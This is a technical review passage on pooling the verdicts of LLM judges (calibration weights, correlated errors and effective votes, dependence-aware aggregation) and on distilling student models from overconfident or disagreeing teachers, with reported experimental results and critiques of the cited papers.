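Zheng and Zhang tested a panel of three frontier models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4) and a panel of seven made up of those three and four others, including the small gpt-oss-20b. Each model stated a probability for every option on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam with up to ten options per question.

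| Panel | Best single model | Majority vote | Equal average | Cooke weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three frontier models | 87.8% | 87.0% | 86.0% | 88.0% |
| Seven mixed models | 88.0% | 84.2% | 83.8% | 87.8% |

Adding weaker models hurt the majority vote and the average by two to three points but hardly affected Cooke weighting. The weighted panel of seven was still no more accurate than Claude Sonnet 4.6 alone, but it made fewer confident errors. It was wrong with more than 70% confidence on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for Claude and 5.0% for the majority vote.

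The method of combining judges matters most when some of them are confidently wrong. Zheng and Zhang added five artificial experts to the three frontier models and made experts that were otherwise reliable give confident wrong answers in economics. Accuracy on the economics questions was 67.4% with equal averaging and 71.6% with a majority vote. It rose to 84.7% with a single Cooke-style weight per model for all subjects, 85.8% with weights based on accuracy in economics, and 88.9% with Cooke weights for economics. Most of the gain came from checking the experts against known answers, and penalizing overconfidence added about three points.

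Real judges may not fail as neatly as these artificial experts, and the test used exam questions rather than preference judgments. But the method needs little data. With the panel of seven, accuracy was 85.9% with five seed questions per subject and 87.4% with fifty.

### Whether to keep weak judges

With a good weighting rule, there may be no need to remove a panel's worst judges. *Calibrate, Don't Curate* argues for keeping every judge, and proves that an extra judge can't worsen the expected quality of the pooled probabilities if the pooling rule is based on exactly how the judges' votes relate to the right answer. Such a rule gives no weight to a judge that adds nothing. It can also reverse a judge's vote, so a judge that is right 30% of the time is as useful as one that is right 70% of the time.

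In practice, the rule has to learn these relations from limited data. The paper tested 38 judges on JudgeBench and measured log loss, the logarithmic penalty used in pretraining. Always answering 50% gives a loss of 0.69.

| Panel and rule, before recalibration | Accuracy | Log loss |
|---|---|---|
| All 38 judges, majority vote | 70.4% | 0.57 |
| All 38 judges, log-odds weights | 73.9% | 1.23 |
| Three most accurate judges, log-odds weights | 80.3% | 0.50 |

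The log-odds weights made the full panel more accurate, but they made its probabilities worse than assigning 50% to every answer. A nearly identical rule gave one answer a probability of at least 90% for 87% of pairs, but that answer was right in only 78% of those pairs. Keeping only the three best judges improved both the accuracy and the probabilities.

The paper reports that recalibrating the pooled probability reverses this result. The full panel's log loss on JudgeBench fell to 0.016, compared with 0.019 for the five best judges, and the full panel also beat them on three other benchmarks. On this evidence, weak judges still help once the panel is calibrated.

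These results look too good, however. Recalibration raised the accuracy of a plain majority vote on new JudgeBench pairs from 70.4% to 100%, but it only passes the share of votes through a fitted curve, which can't identify the wrong verdicts. The simplest explanation is that the data coded the right answer the same way in every pair, so the curve was fitted to pick that code however the judges voted. If so, we can learn little about weak judges from the comparison. The theorem still holds, but the results before recalibration favour a small panel of good judges.

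### Judges that make the same mistakes

The log-odds weights probably produced such extreme probabilities because they treated the 38 judges as independent evidence. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how far from independent such judges are. The nine judges came from seven developers and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. On three of the four tasks, they read short texts and judged, for example, whether one sentence follows from another. A hundred people had labelled each item, and the majority label counted as right. The fourth task was RewardBench.

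To measure shared errors, Kohli lists each judge's results as 1 for a wrong verdict and 0 for a right one, and computes the correlation between the lists for every pair of judges. If $\bar\phi$ is the average correlation and $k$ the number of judges, the number of effective votes is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\,\bar\phi}$$

This equals $k$ with no correlation and 1 with perfect correlation, since the other judges then only repeat the first. On MNLI, one of the sentence tasks, the average correlation was 0.391, so nine judges gave $9/(1 + 8 \times 0.391) = 2.18$ effective votes. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\bar\phi$, so any number of similarly correlated judges would give fewer than 2.6 effective votes.

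The table compares the panel with its best member and with a simulation in which the judges had the same error rates but erred independently.

| Task | Effective votes | Majority of nine | Best single judge | If errors were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94.0% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 91.7% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96.3% |
| RewardBench | 1.99 | 92.7% | 95.5% | 99.5% |

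The best single judge beat the panel on three of the four tasks and nearly tied with it on the fourth. This comparison slightly favours the single judge, because Kohli picked that judge using the same items.

Some of the shared "errors" on the sentence tasks may be reasonable readings that a minority of people also chose, since Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed. That can't be the whole explanation, because there were still only 2.67 effective votes on MNLI items where at least 80% of people agreed, and RewardBench, which has a fixed right answer for each pair, had the second-lowest number of all the conditions tested.

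Choosing judges from different developers didn't help much. The average correlation was about 0.44 between judges from the same developer and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different developers. Asking the judges to reason step by step lowered the effective number of votes on MNLI from 2.18 to 1.94.

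Better weights made little difference either. Kohli weighted each judge by its accuracy on gold labels, which raised accuracy on MNLI from 72.0% to 72.2%. This closed about 1% of the gap to the independent simulation, and the weighting did not improve accuracy on the other tasks. The paper reports that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap. That figure comes from Dawid–Skene, which estimates each judge's error rates from the pattern of votes, without gold labels. Dawid–Skene reached 89.5% accuracy on AlphaNLI but did worse than a plain vote on MNLI. A third method, which used gold labels and the correlations between judges, closed 21% of the gap on RewardBench but lost accuracy on AlphaNLI.

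Accuracy weights achieved so little because the judges' error rates on MNLI ranged only from 28% to 36%, so their weights were similar and the weighted vote seldom differed from a plain one. Judges that share a mistake also add all their weight to the same wrong answer. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 MNLI items, and no set of positive weights can correct those.

Adding more judges doesn't solve the problem. Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, ran 32 judges on the same three sentence tasks and found 1.97 to 2.23 effective votes, and only 1.68 on a set of online comments that people had rated for toxicity. They also found that the share of judges choosing each label matched the share of people choosing it about as closely as two to four randomly chosen people would (2.30 on MNLI, 3.75 on SNLI and 3.45 on AlphaNLI). A large panel is therefore a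 poor substitute for surveying people on contested items.

Choosing judges that make different errors may make a panel slightly more accurate. Li and colleagues started with the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two with judges that erred on different items. The replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd in accuracy, yet the panels became 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate. The researchers chose and scored these panels on the same items, so some of this gain is probably luck.

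### Discounting agreement

When judges share mistakes, their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears. In Kohli's MNLI test, all nine judges agreed on 319 items and were wrong on 9.1% of them, whereas independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. Agreement was still informative, because the panel was wrong on 37% of the items where the judges disagreed. Agreement can therefore help decide which verdicts to keep, but multiplying the judges' probabilities would wrongly treat their verdicts as independent.

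Adding judges' likelihood gaps overstates confidence when the judges share a bias. Suppose three judges each favour the longer answer by 3 nats because of its length. Their gaps add up to 9 nats, or 99.99% confidence, even though all three verdicts rest on the same bad reason. Recalibrating each judge separately doesn't fix this. Each judge may be right 95% of the time at 3 nats, as it should be, but if the three always fail on the same pairs, their unanimous verdict is also right only 95% of the time.

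A simple correction divides the sum of the gaps by the denominator of the effective-votes formula:

$$g_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{\sum_j g_j}{1 + (k-1)\,\rho}$$

This is the same as multiplying the average gap by the number of effective votes. It is exact if the gaps are calibrated and, given the right answer, normally distributed with equal spread and the same correlation $\rho$ between every two judges. If nine judges each favour A by 1.10 nats (a 75% probability that A is right), the plain sum is 9.9 nats (99.995%). With a correlation of 0.391, the pooled gap is 2.4 nats (92%). With perfect correlation, it is 1.10 nats, the same as for one judge.

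Dividing by a constant makes the panel less confident without changing its verdicts. To change the verdicts, the pooling rule has to take account of which judges agree. Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models*, use a rule with an extra term for every pair of judges. If $J_j$ is 1 when judge $j$ votes yes and 0 when it votes no, the log-odds of yes are

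$$b_0 + \sum_j a_j J_j + \sum_{j<k} b_{jk}\, J_j J_k$$

Suppose two judges call any comment with a swear word toxic. A yes from either one is some evidence of toxicity, but a second yes adds little because the same word triggered both. A negative $b_{jk}$ subtracts this overlap, which the combining rule would otherwise count twice.

How closely judges agree can be more informative than which answer they favour. Balasubramanian and colleagues analyse an extreme case in which each judge alone is no better than a coin toss. When the right answer is yes, nearly all the judges vote the same way, sometimes for yes and sometimes for no, and when it is no, their votes scatter. Taking the majority vote is useless here, but with enough judges, checking how closely they agree identifies the right answer almost every time.

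The tests used six judges, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. The rule learned its terms from the judges' votes, without gold labels. Compared with a weighted vote that treated the judges as independent, it raised accuracy from 82% to 90% in judging whether a passage answers a question, from 72% to 79% in identifying toxic comments, and from 61% to 68% in judging whether a summary is correct.

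Kohli's conclusion that no weighting scheme can extract a third independent vote is therefore too strong. The effective-votes formula describes how much an equal-weight average gains from extra judges, and a rule that uses the pattern of agreement can gain more. But the comparison by Balasubramanian and colleagues leaves out the best single judge, so these gains don't show that the panel was better than that judge alone. The rule also needs plenty of data because it depends on how often each pair of judges agrees, and the number of pairs grows from 15 with six judges to 496 with 32.

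### A procedure for pooling gaps

None of these experiments pooled likelihood gaps directly, so anyone who does should test the result on labelled pairs from the intended use. They can fit the pooling rule on half of the pairs and test it on the other half. A coin toss should decide which answer in each pair is called A. Otherwise the fitted rule can learn to always pick A, as seems to have happened in *Calibrate, Don't Curate*.

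The first step is to average each judge's gap over both orders of the answers and recalibrate it on the first half. The next is to cap the gap at what the judge's record supports. For example, if a judge was right on 57 of its 60 most confident labelled verdicts, the formula with one imaginary verdict on each side caps its gap at $\log(58/4)$, or 2.7 nats. In the three-judge example, applying a 2.7-nat cap to the third judge would alone leave the total at 0.8 nats in favour of A, or 68%. If judges' reliability differs between kinds of question, each kind needs its own recalibration and cap, provided there are enough labels.

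The next step is to compute how strongly the judges' errors correlate and how many effective votes the panel has. Kohli suggests caution when there are fewer than half as many effective votes as judges, which was true of every panel in that study. If two judges nearly always err together, dropping one saves money and loses little. The remaining judges' summed gaps can then be divided as above. The correlation between right-or-wrong verdicts only roughly approximates the correlation between gaps, and often underestimates it, so the pooled gap needs recalibrating too. With several hundred labels and only a few judges, logistic regression on all the gaps can replace most of these steps, because it tends to give redundant judges less weight.

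The last step is to compare the panel with its best single member on the second half of the pairs, choosing that member by its results on the first half. Only the pairs on which the two disagree affect the comparison. If the panel is right on 30 of those and the single judge on 20, the panel's lead is about 1.4 standard errors, which could easily be chance. The single judge should also get as much compute as the panel, for instance by judging each pair several times, which was enough to bring DeepSeek-R1 within three pairs of the best panel on JudgeBench. A panel that isn't clearly more accurate may still be worth the money if it makes fewer confident mistakes or if disagreements among its members identify pairs that people should check. Otherwise, the best judge alone is about as good and cheaper to run.

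## Weighting teachers by confidence when training a model

When a judge or a panel gets one pair wrong, the mistake usually affects only that pair. But if a developer trains a new model on the verdict, the new model may repeat the mistake on every similar pair. Researchers call this training distillation, with the judge as the teacher and the new model as the student.

A developer can use a teacher's likelihood gap in several ways when training a student. One is to turn the gap into a soft label, so that the student learns to match the teacher's probability (say, 80% for A) instead of treating A as certain. Another is to train only on pairs where the gap is wide. With several teachers, the developer can also give more weight to the more confident ones. These methods all help if the teacher's confident verdicts are right, but they don't protect the student from confident mistakes.

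### How a confident error reaches the student

Let $p$ be the teacher's probability for answer A and $q$ the student's. Training on soft labels minimises

$$L = -p \log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

The slope of this loss with respect to the student's gap is $q - p$, so training pushes that gap towards A with a strength of $p - q$. Suppose B is right, the teacher favours A, and the student starts with 50% on each answer. The table shows how strongly each method pushes the student towards the wrong answer.

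| Teacher's confidence in the wrong answer | Hard label | Soft label | Hard label, only if confidence is at least 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 99% | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 |

Soft labels and filtering both reduce the harm from errors the teacher makes with low confidence, but they barely reduce the harm from confident errors. That would be fine if the teacher were calibrated, because it would give 99 right labels at 99% confidence for every wrong one. But one judge in the section on human labels was right only 61% of the time when its token probabilities averaged 98%, and a student trained on its soft labels would learn to be 98% confident too.

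It also matters whether the errors follow a pattern. If 10% of the labels are wrong at random, most labels on any kind of pair are still right, and the student can end up more accurate than its teacher. If the teacher is wrong whenever the worse answer is longer, the student can fit the wrong labels by learning to prefer longer answers.

Filtering can also remove the wrong items. Suppose a developer has 1,000 labelled pairs. On 700 ordinary pairs, the teacher is at least 90% confident and makes 35 mistakes. On 100 misleading pairs, it is just as confident and makes 80 mistakes. On the other 200, people are evenly divided and the teacher gives its favoured answer a probability of about 55%. A filter at 90% keeps all 115 mistakes and removes the 200 contested pairs, on which the teacher's uncertainty was justified. The student then has no near ties in its training data, so it must generalize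 to contested questions from pairs where the teacher strongly favoured one answer. Soft labels on all 1,000 pairs would have preserved the teacher's uncertainty about the contested ones.

### Clamping probabilities after reasoning

*Constitutional AI* (2022), which describes how Anthropic trained a chatbot with feedback from a model, is an early example of both the value and the limits of soft labels. A feedback model received two responses and one of 16 written principles, and chose the less harmful response. The probabilities it assigned to the two option letters became the soft labels for training a reward model on 182,831 pairs.

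When the feedback model answered without reasoning, soft labels worked much better than hard ones, which the paper attributes to the probabilities being fairly well calibrated. When the model reasoned first, its probabilities were close to 0 or 1, as with other judges that reason. The researchers therefore clamped the probabilities, replacing any value outside a fixed range with the nearest end of the range. Without clamping, the chatbot learned to give more extreme responses. A range of 20% to 80% improved the results slightly and 40% to 60% improved them further, so they used the narrower range. The paper presents these comparisons as qualitative impressions and gives no separate scores for the two ranges.

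The formula from the section on preference training suggests why such a severe limit could help. A reward model that fits a label of 99.9% exactly gives the two responses scores that differ by 6.9 nats. Training with $\beta = 0.1$ would multiply that difference by ten, to 69 nats, compared with about 4 nats for a label of 60%.

Clamping makes the labels less extreme, but it doesn't correct any of them. If nearly all the probabilities are close to 0 or 1, nearly all the clamped labels are 40% or 60%, so a wrong verdict influences training as strongly as a right one. The clamped labels also don't indicate which verdicts were doubtful. Sampling several arguments for each pair and averaging the probabilities could recover some of that information, but would take more compute.

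### Tests of filtering by confidence

The best tests of filtering come from research on weak-to-strong generalization, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2023. They wanted to know how people might supervise models more capable than themselves, and used a small model as a stand-in for the people. The small model labels the training data, a larger model trains on those labels, and the researchers compare the result with the same large model trained on correct labels. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, give the usual measure, the performance gap recovered:

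$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{student trained on correct labels} - \text{teacher}}$$

If the teacher scores 50%, the student 60% and a student trained on correct labels 70%, the PGR is 50%. In the early experiments, students consistently scored higher than their teachers but lower than students trained on correct labels.

Shi and colleagues filtered the labels by self-consistency. The teacher answered each maths problem ten times, and its confidence was the share of attempts that gave the most common answer. With Llama 3 8B as the teacher and Llama 3 70B as the student, filtering raised the student's accuracy on school maths problems from 75.2% to 80.3%. With a pair of DeepSeek models, accuracy rose from 62.4% to 71.1%.

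Tightening the filter kept making the labels more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse. The filter was removing the hard problems. On a harder maths dataset, the average difficulty of the remaining problems fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share that were about counting and probability fell from 10.8% to 4.3%. Shi and colleagues recovered some of the discarded problems by having the newly trained student answer them and keeping the answers it gave consistently. Training the original large model again on the enlarged set raised accuracy on the school problems to 81.5% for Llama and 72.9% for DeepSeek, although these are the best results from several thresholds.

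The likelihood of a single answer is a different signal from repeated answers, and it did much worse in a newer test. *Trust Functions* (Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi, 2026) compared several ways of choosing a fixed number of labels from a weak teacher. One used the average log-probability of the tokens in the teacher's answer, another used the teacher's stated confidence, and a third used a small classifier that predicted from the teacher's internal state whether the answer was right. The table gives the average change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing labels at random. The averages cover eight teacher-student pairs each for general knowledge and chess puzzles, and four for maths.

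| How the labels were chosen | General knowledge | Maths | Chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | – | −0.4 | −1.0 |
| Log-probability | +0.1 | +0.2 | +2.7 |
| Classifier | +2.4 | +1.1 | +4.6 |
| Correct labels instead of the teacher's | +2.5 | +2.0 | +6.8 |

Filtering by log-probability barely helped on general knowledge and maths, but it clearly helped on chess. Giving the teacher five worked examples beforehand raised the gain from filtering on general knowledge to 1.5 points, so some of the weakness came from the original prompt. The classifier did better than log-probability filtering in nearly every case and almost matched correct labels on general knowledge.

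The classifier needs labelled data, though not necessarily from the target dataset. For general knowledge, Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained it on one multiple-choice exam and applied it to others. The classifier did worse when the format changed, for instance from multiple choice to chess. When they used a small labelled sample to set a cutoff that allowed at most 10% wrong labels, they could keep only 16% of the pool.

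On chess, the largest student did better with the classifier's selection (44.1%) than with correct labels on randomly chosen puzzles (39.9%). The classifier had picked easier puzzles on average, which seems to conflict with the finding that removing hard problems hurts. To check the effect of difficulty, Uzunoğlu and colleagues chose puzzles at random with the same mix of difficulty as the classifier's selection. This helped the two smaller students they tested and slightly hurt the two larger ones. Easy examples may therefore help a weak student and limit a strong one, in which case the best cutoff depends on the student as well as the teacher.

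### Two teachers who disagree

With several teachers, a common rule gives more weight to those with lower entropy, that is, those that concentrate their probability on fewer tokens. Flouro and Chadwick (2026), in *Adaptive Weighting in Knowledge Distillation*, illustrate it with two teachers and three tokens. If teacher $k$ has entropy $H_k$, its weight is

$$w_k = \frac{1/H_k}{\sum_j 1/H_j}$$

The entropies printed in the paper, 0.68 and 1.52, are wrong. Entropy over three tokens can't exceed 1.10 nats, and the printed figures are wrong in bits too. The correct values are 0.61 and 1.08 nats, which give weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

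| Token | Confident teacher | Unsure teacher | Equal weights | Entropy weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| b | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| c | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.12 |

Flouro and Chadwick assume that token a is right, so the weighting looks like an improvement because it raises the probability of a from 0.60 to 0.66. But the formula doesn't depend on which token is right. If b is right, the same weights lower the probability of the right token from 0.25 to 0.22.

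Moving from equal weights to entropy weights lowers the logarithmic penalty by 0.09 nats when a is right, but raises it by 0.12 when b is right and by 0.20 when c is. If b and c share the remaining cases in the same 5:3 ratio as under equal weights, entropy weighting lowers the average penalty only when a is right more than about 63% of the time, and we need labels to check that.

The rule is most dangerous with an extremely confident teacher. Suppose one teacher gives the wrong answer to a two-way question 99.9% probability, and the other gives the right answer 60%. Their entropies are 0.008 and 0.67 nats, so the wrong teacher gets 99% of the weight and the right answer ends up with less than 1% probability. Flouro and Chadwick recommend limits on the weights, and one of their examples uses a minimum of 0.2. Here that would raise the right answer to 12%, still far below the wrong answer's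 88%. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, the student comes to match the weighted mixture, whether or not the mixture favours the right answer.

### Choosing teachers by direction or expertise

*MOPD-Router* (2026) tested weighting by confidence on real models. It had three teachers, which were versions of Qwen3 4B specialised in maths, code and following instructions. The student wrote an answer, and each teacher scored every token of it. If $y_t$ is the token the student wrote at position $t$, the training signal there is

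$$A_t = \sum_i w_{i,t}\,\bigl[\log p_i(y_t) - \log p_{\text{student}}(y_t)\bigr]$$

Each teacher pushes the student's probability for the token up if it assigns the token a higher probability than the student did, and down if it assigns a lower one. When teachers were weighted by confidence, a teacher whose entropy was 0.2 nats lower than another's got about seven times as much weight.

The alternative method weighted teachers by whether their corrections drew on their special training. The researchers compared each teacher with the general model it came from to see how the training had changed its probabilities for the student's 16 most likely tokens. They then compared the teacher with the student on the same tokens to see how it would change the student's probabilities. A teacher got weight only if the two sets of changes pointed in a similar direction, and it got more weight the more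 similar they were. The table gives average scores over nine benchmarks.

| Student and training prompts | Equal weights | One teacher per subject | By confidence | By expertise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7B, mixed prompts | 34.5 | 36.3 | 34.7 | 38.6 |
| 4B, mixed prompts | 47.9 | 48.8 | 48.1 | 53.8 |
| 1.7B, prompts sorted by subject | 35.8 | 37.5 | 37.5 | 40.2 |
| 4B, prompts sorted by subject | 48.2 | 50.6 | 50.5 | 54.6 |

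Weighting by confidence beat equal weights by 0.2 to 2.3 points, but it was never noticeably better than sending each prompt to the teacher for its subject. Weighting by expertise beat equal weights by 4.1 to 6.4 points. The maths teacher had much lower entropy than the others throughout, so confidence weighting gave it extra weight regardless of the prompt. Correcting for this helped only a little. A teacher can also have high entropy at a token because several good continuations exist, and its predictions may matter most there.

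A teacher model's expertise doesn't prove that its corrections are right either. If specialized training has given a maths teacher a bad habit, a correction that reflects the habit will still match its expertise perfectly.

In *Every Token Needs Its Own Teacher*, Luo, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the direction of the teachers' corrections instead. Their seven teachers were copies of the student that could see all or part of a worked solution. At each token, the teachers voted on whether the token should become more or less likely. The method then picked the teacher in the majority whose probabilities differed most from the student's. The table shows average accuracy on three maths contests for Qwen3 1.7B.

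| Rule for each token | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| No further training | 51.1% |
| Average over all teachers | 53.7% |
| Random teacher | 53.6% |
| Most different teacher, without a vote | 52.9% |
| Random teacher from the majority | 56.6% |
| Most different teacher from the majority | 57.0% |

Most of the gain came from the vote. Choosing the teacher with the strongest correction did worse than averaging when the correction's direction hadn't been checked first, and helped slightly when the majority agreed with that direction. The method did only slightly better than its best single teacher, which scored 56.2%. Luo and colleagues also reported each method's best test score from several checkpoints, so differences this small are uncertain.

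The teachers' majority vote was probably unusually reliable because every teacher could see the correct final answer. Ordinary judges can't see it and often make the same mistakes (see the section on combining judges), so a vote among them could reinforce a shared bias.

An older method, from *Heuristic-Free Multi-Teacher Learning* (Nguyen, Chu and colleagues, 2024), keeps the teachers separate. The student receives a teacher's name as part of its input and learns to predict that teacher's confidence. Human labels have their own name, and after training the student is used to predict what a human would say. An overconfident teacher therefore mainly affects the student's predictions about that teacher. On image labelling, the student's area under the precision-recall curve was 84.0%, compared with 82.2% for Gemini, its best model teacher. But the experiments don't include a student trained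 on averaged labels, so some of the gain may come from having more data.

### Training on contested preferences

Nearly all of these tests used maths, code, chess or exam questions, where a program or an answer key can check the result. They show whether a method passes on fewer errors, but they provide little evidence about questions on which people disagree.

Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, worked with preference data that include deliberately controversial prompts. Ordinary DPO uses one value of $\beta$ for every pair, which assumes that all preferences are equally strong. MixDPO learns a distribution of values from the data and averages over it:

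$$L = -\log \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\bigl[\sigma(\beta\,\Delta r)\bigr]$$

where $\Delta r$ is how much training has widened the gap in favour of the preferred response. The aim is to give ambiguous pairs less influence without having to identify them in advance.

The effect is largest on pairs where the student strongly favours the answer that the label rejects. Suppose $\beta$ is equally likely to be 0.05 or 0.15, and training has so far moved the gap 20 nats against the label. The pull towards the label is then 0.052, compared with 0.088 when $\beta$ is always 0.1. The weaker pull is useful if the label is a mistake, but it could also reduce the influence of a minority's sincere preference once the student has learned to favour the majority's answers.

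MixDPO raised Pythia 2.8B's overall win rate by up to 11.2 points, as judged by GPT-4 Turbo. On PRISM, a dataset with a wide range of annotators, it also widened the average gap in favour of the responses that people in different demographic groups had preferred. Imai and colleagues count a wider gap as better. This is a reasonable check that no group's preferences have been lost, but the right gap may be narrow on a contested question, so the result doesn't show that the model learned how people were split.

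### Replacing the verdict instead of weighting it

If a teacher's confident verdicts are often wrong, taking labels from its internal state may help more than reweighting its verdicts. Mukherjee and Sitaram tested this with the probes described in the section on length and style. They labelled the same pairs in three ways, using a judge's verdicts, a probe on the judge's internal state, and human (gold) labels. They then trained a small model on each set of labels with DPO and measured how often it agreed with human labels on new pairs.

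| Pairs | Student | Verdict labels | Probe labels | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLMBar, adversarial | 1.5B | 0.463 | 0.787 | 0.825 |
| LLMBar, adversarial | 3B | 0.625 | 0.775 | 0.863 |
| RewardBench 2 | 1.5B | 0.906 | 0.931 | 0.960 |

On the adversarial pairs, the verdict labels were right only 53% of the time, and the smaller student trained on them did slightly worse than chance. Training on probe labels instead closed about 90% of the gap to training on gold labels. Filtering the verdicts by margin would probably not have achieved this, because the judges' wide-margin verdicts were no more accurate than the rest on this benchmark.

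The size of the gain is specific to LLMBar. On RewardBench 2, where the verdict labels already worked well, the probe's advantage was at most three points, and it was largest with only a few hundred training pairs. The LLMBar test had only 80 pairs, so each figure has a margin of error of roughly 8 to 11 points. Always choosing the shorter answer would also score about 80% on LLMBar's adversarial pairs, so the student may have learned little more than to prefer short answers.

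A developer who has the human labels needed to train a probe can run the same comparison before a large training run. The developer labels one pool of pairs with each method under consideration, trains a small student on each version, and tests the students on human-labelled pairs kept out of training. The test set should include pairs on which the teacher was confident and wrong, because the methods are most likely to differ on those pairs.
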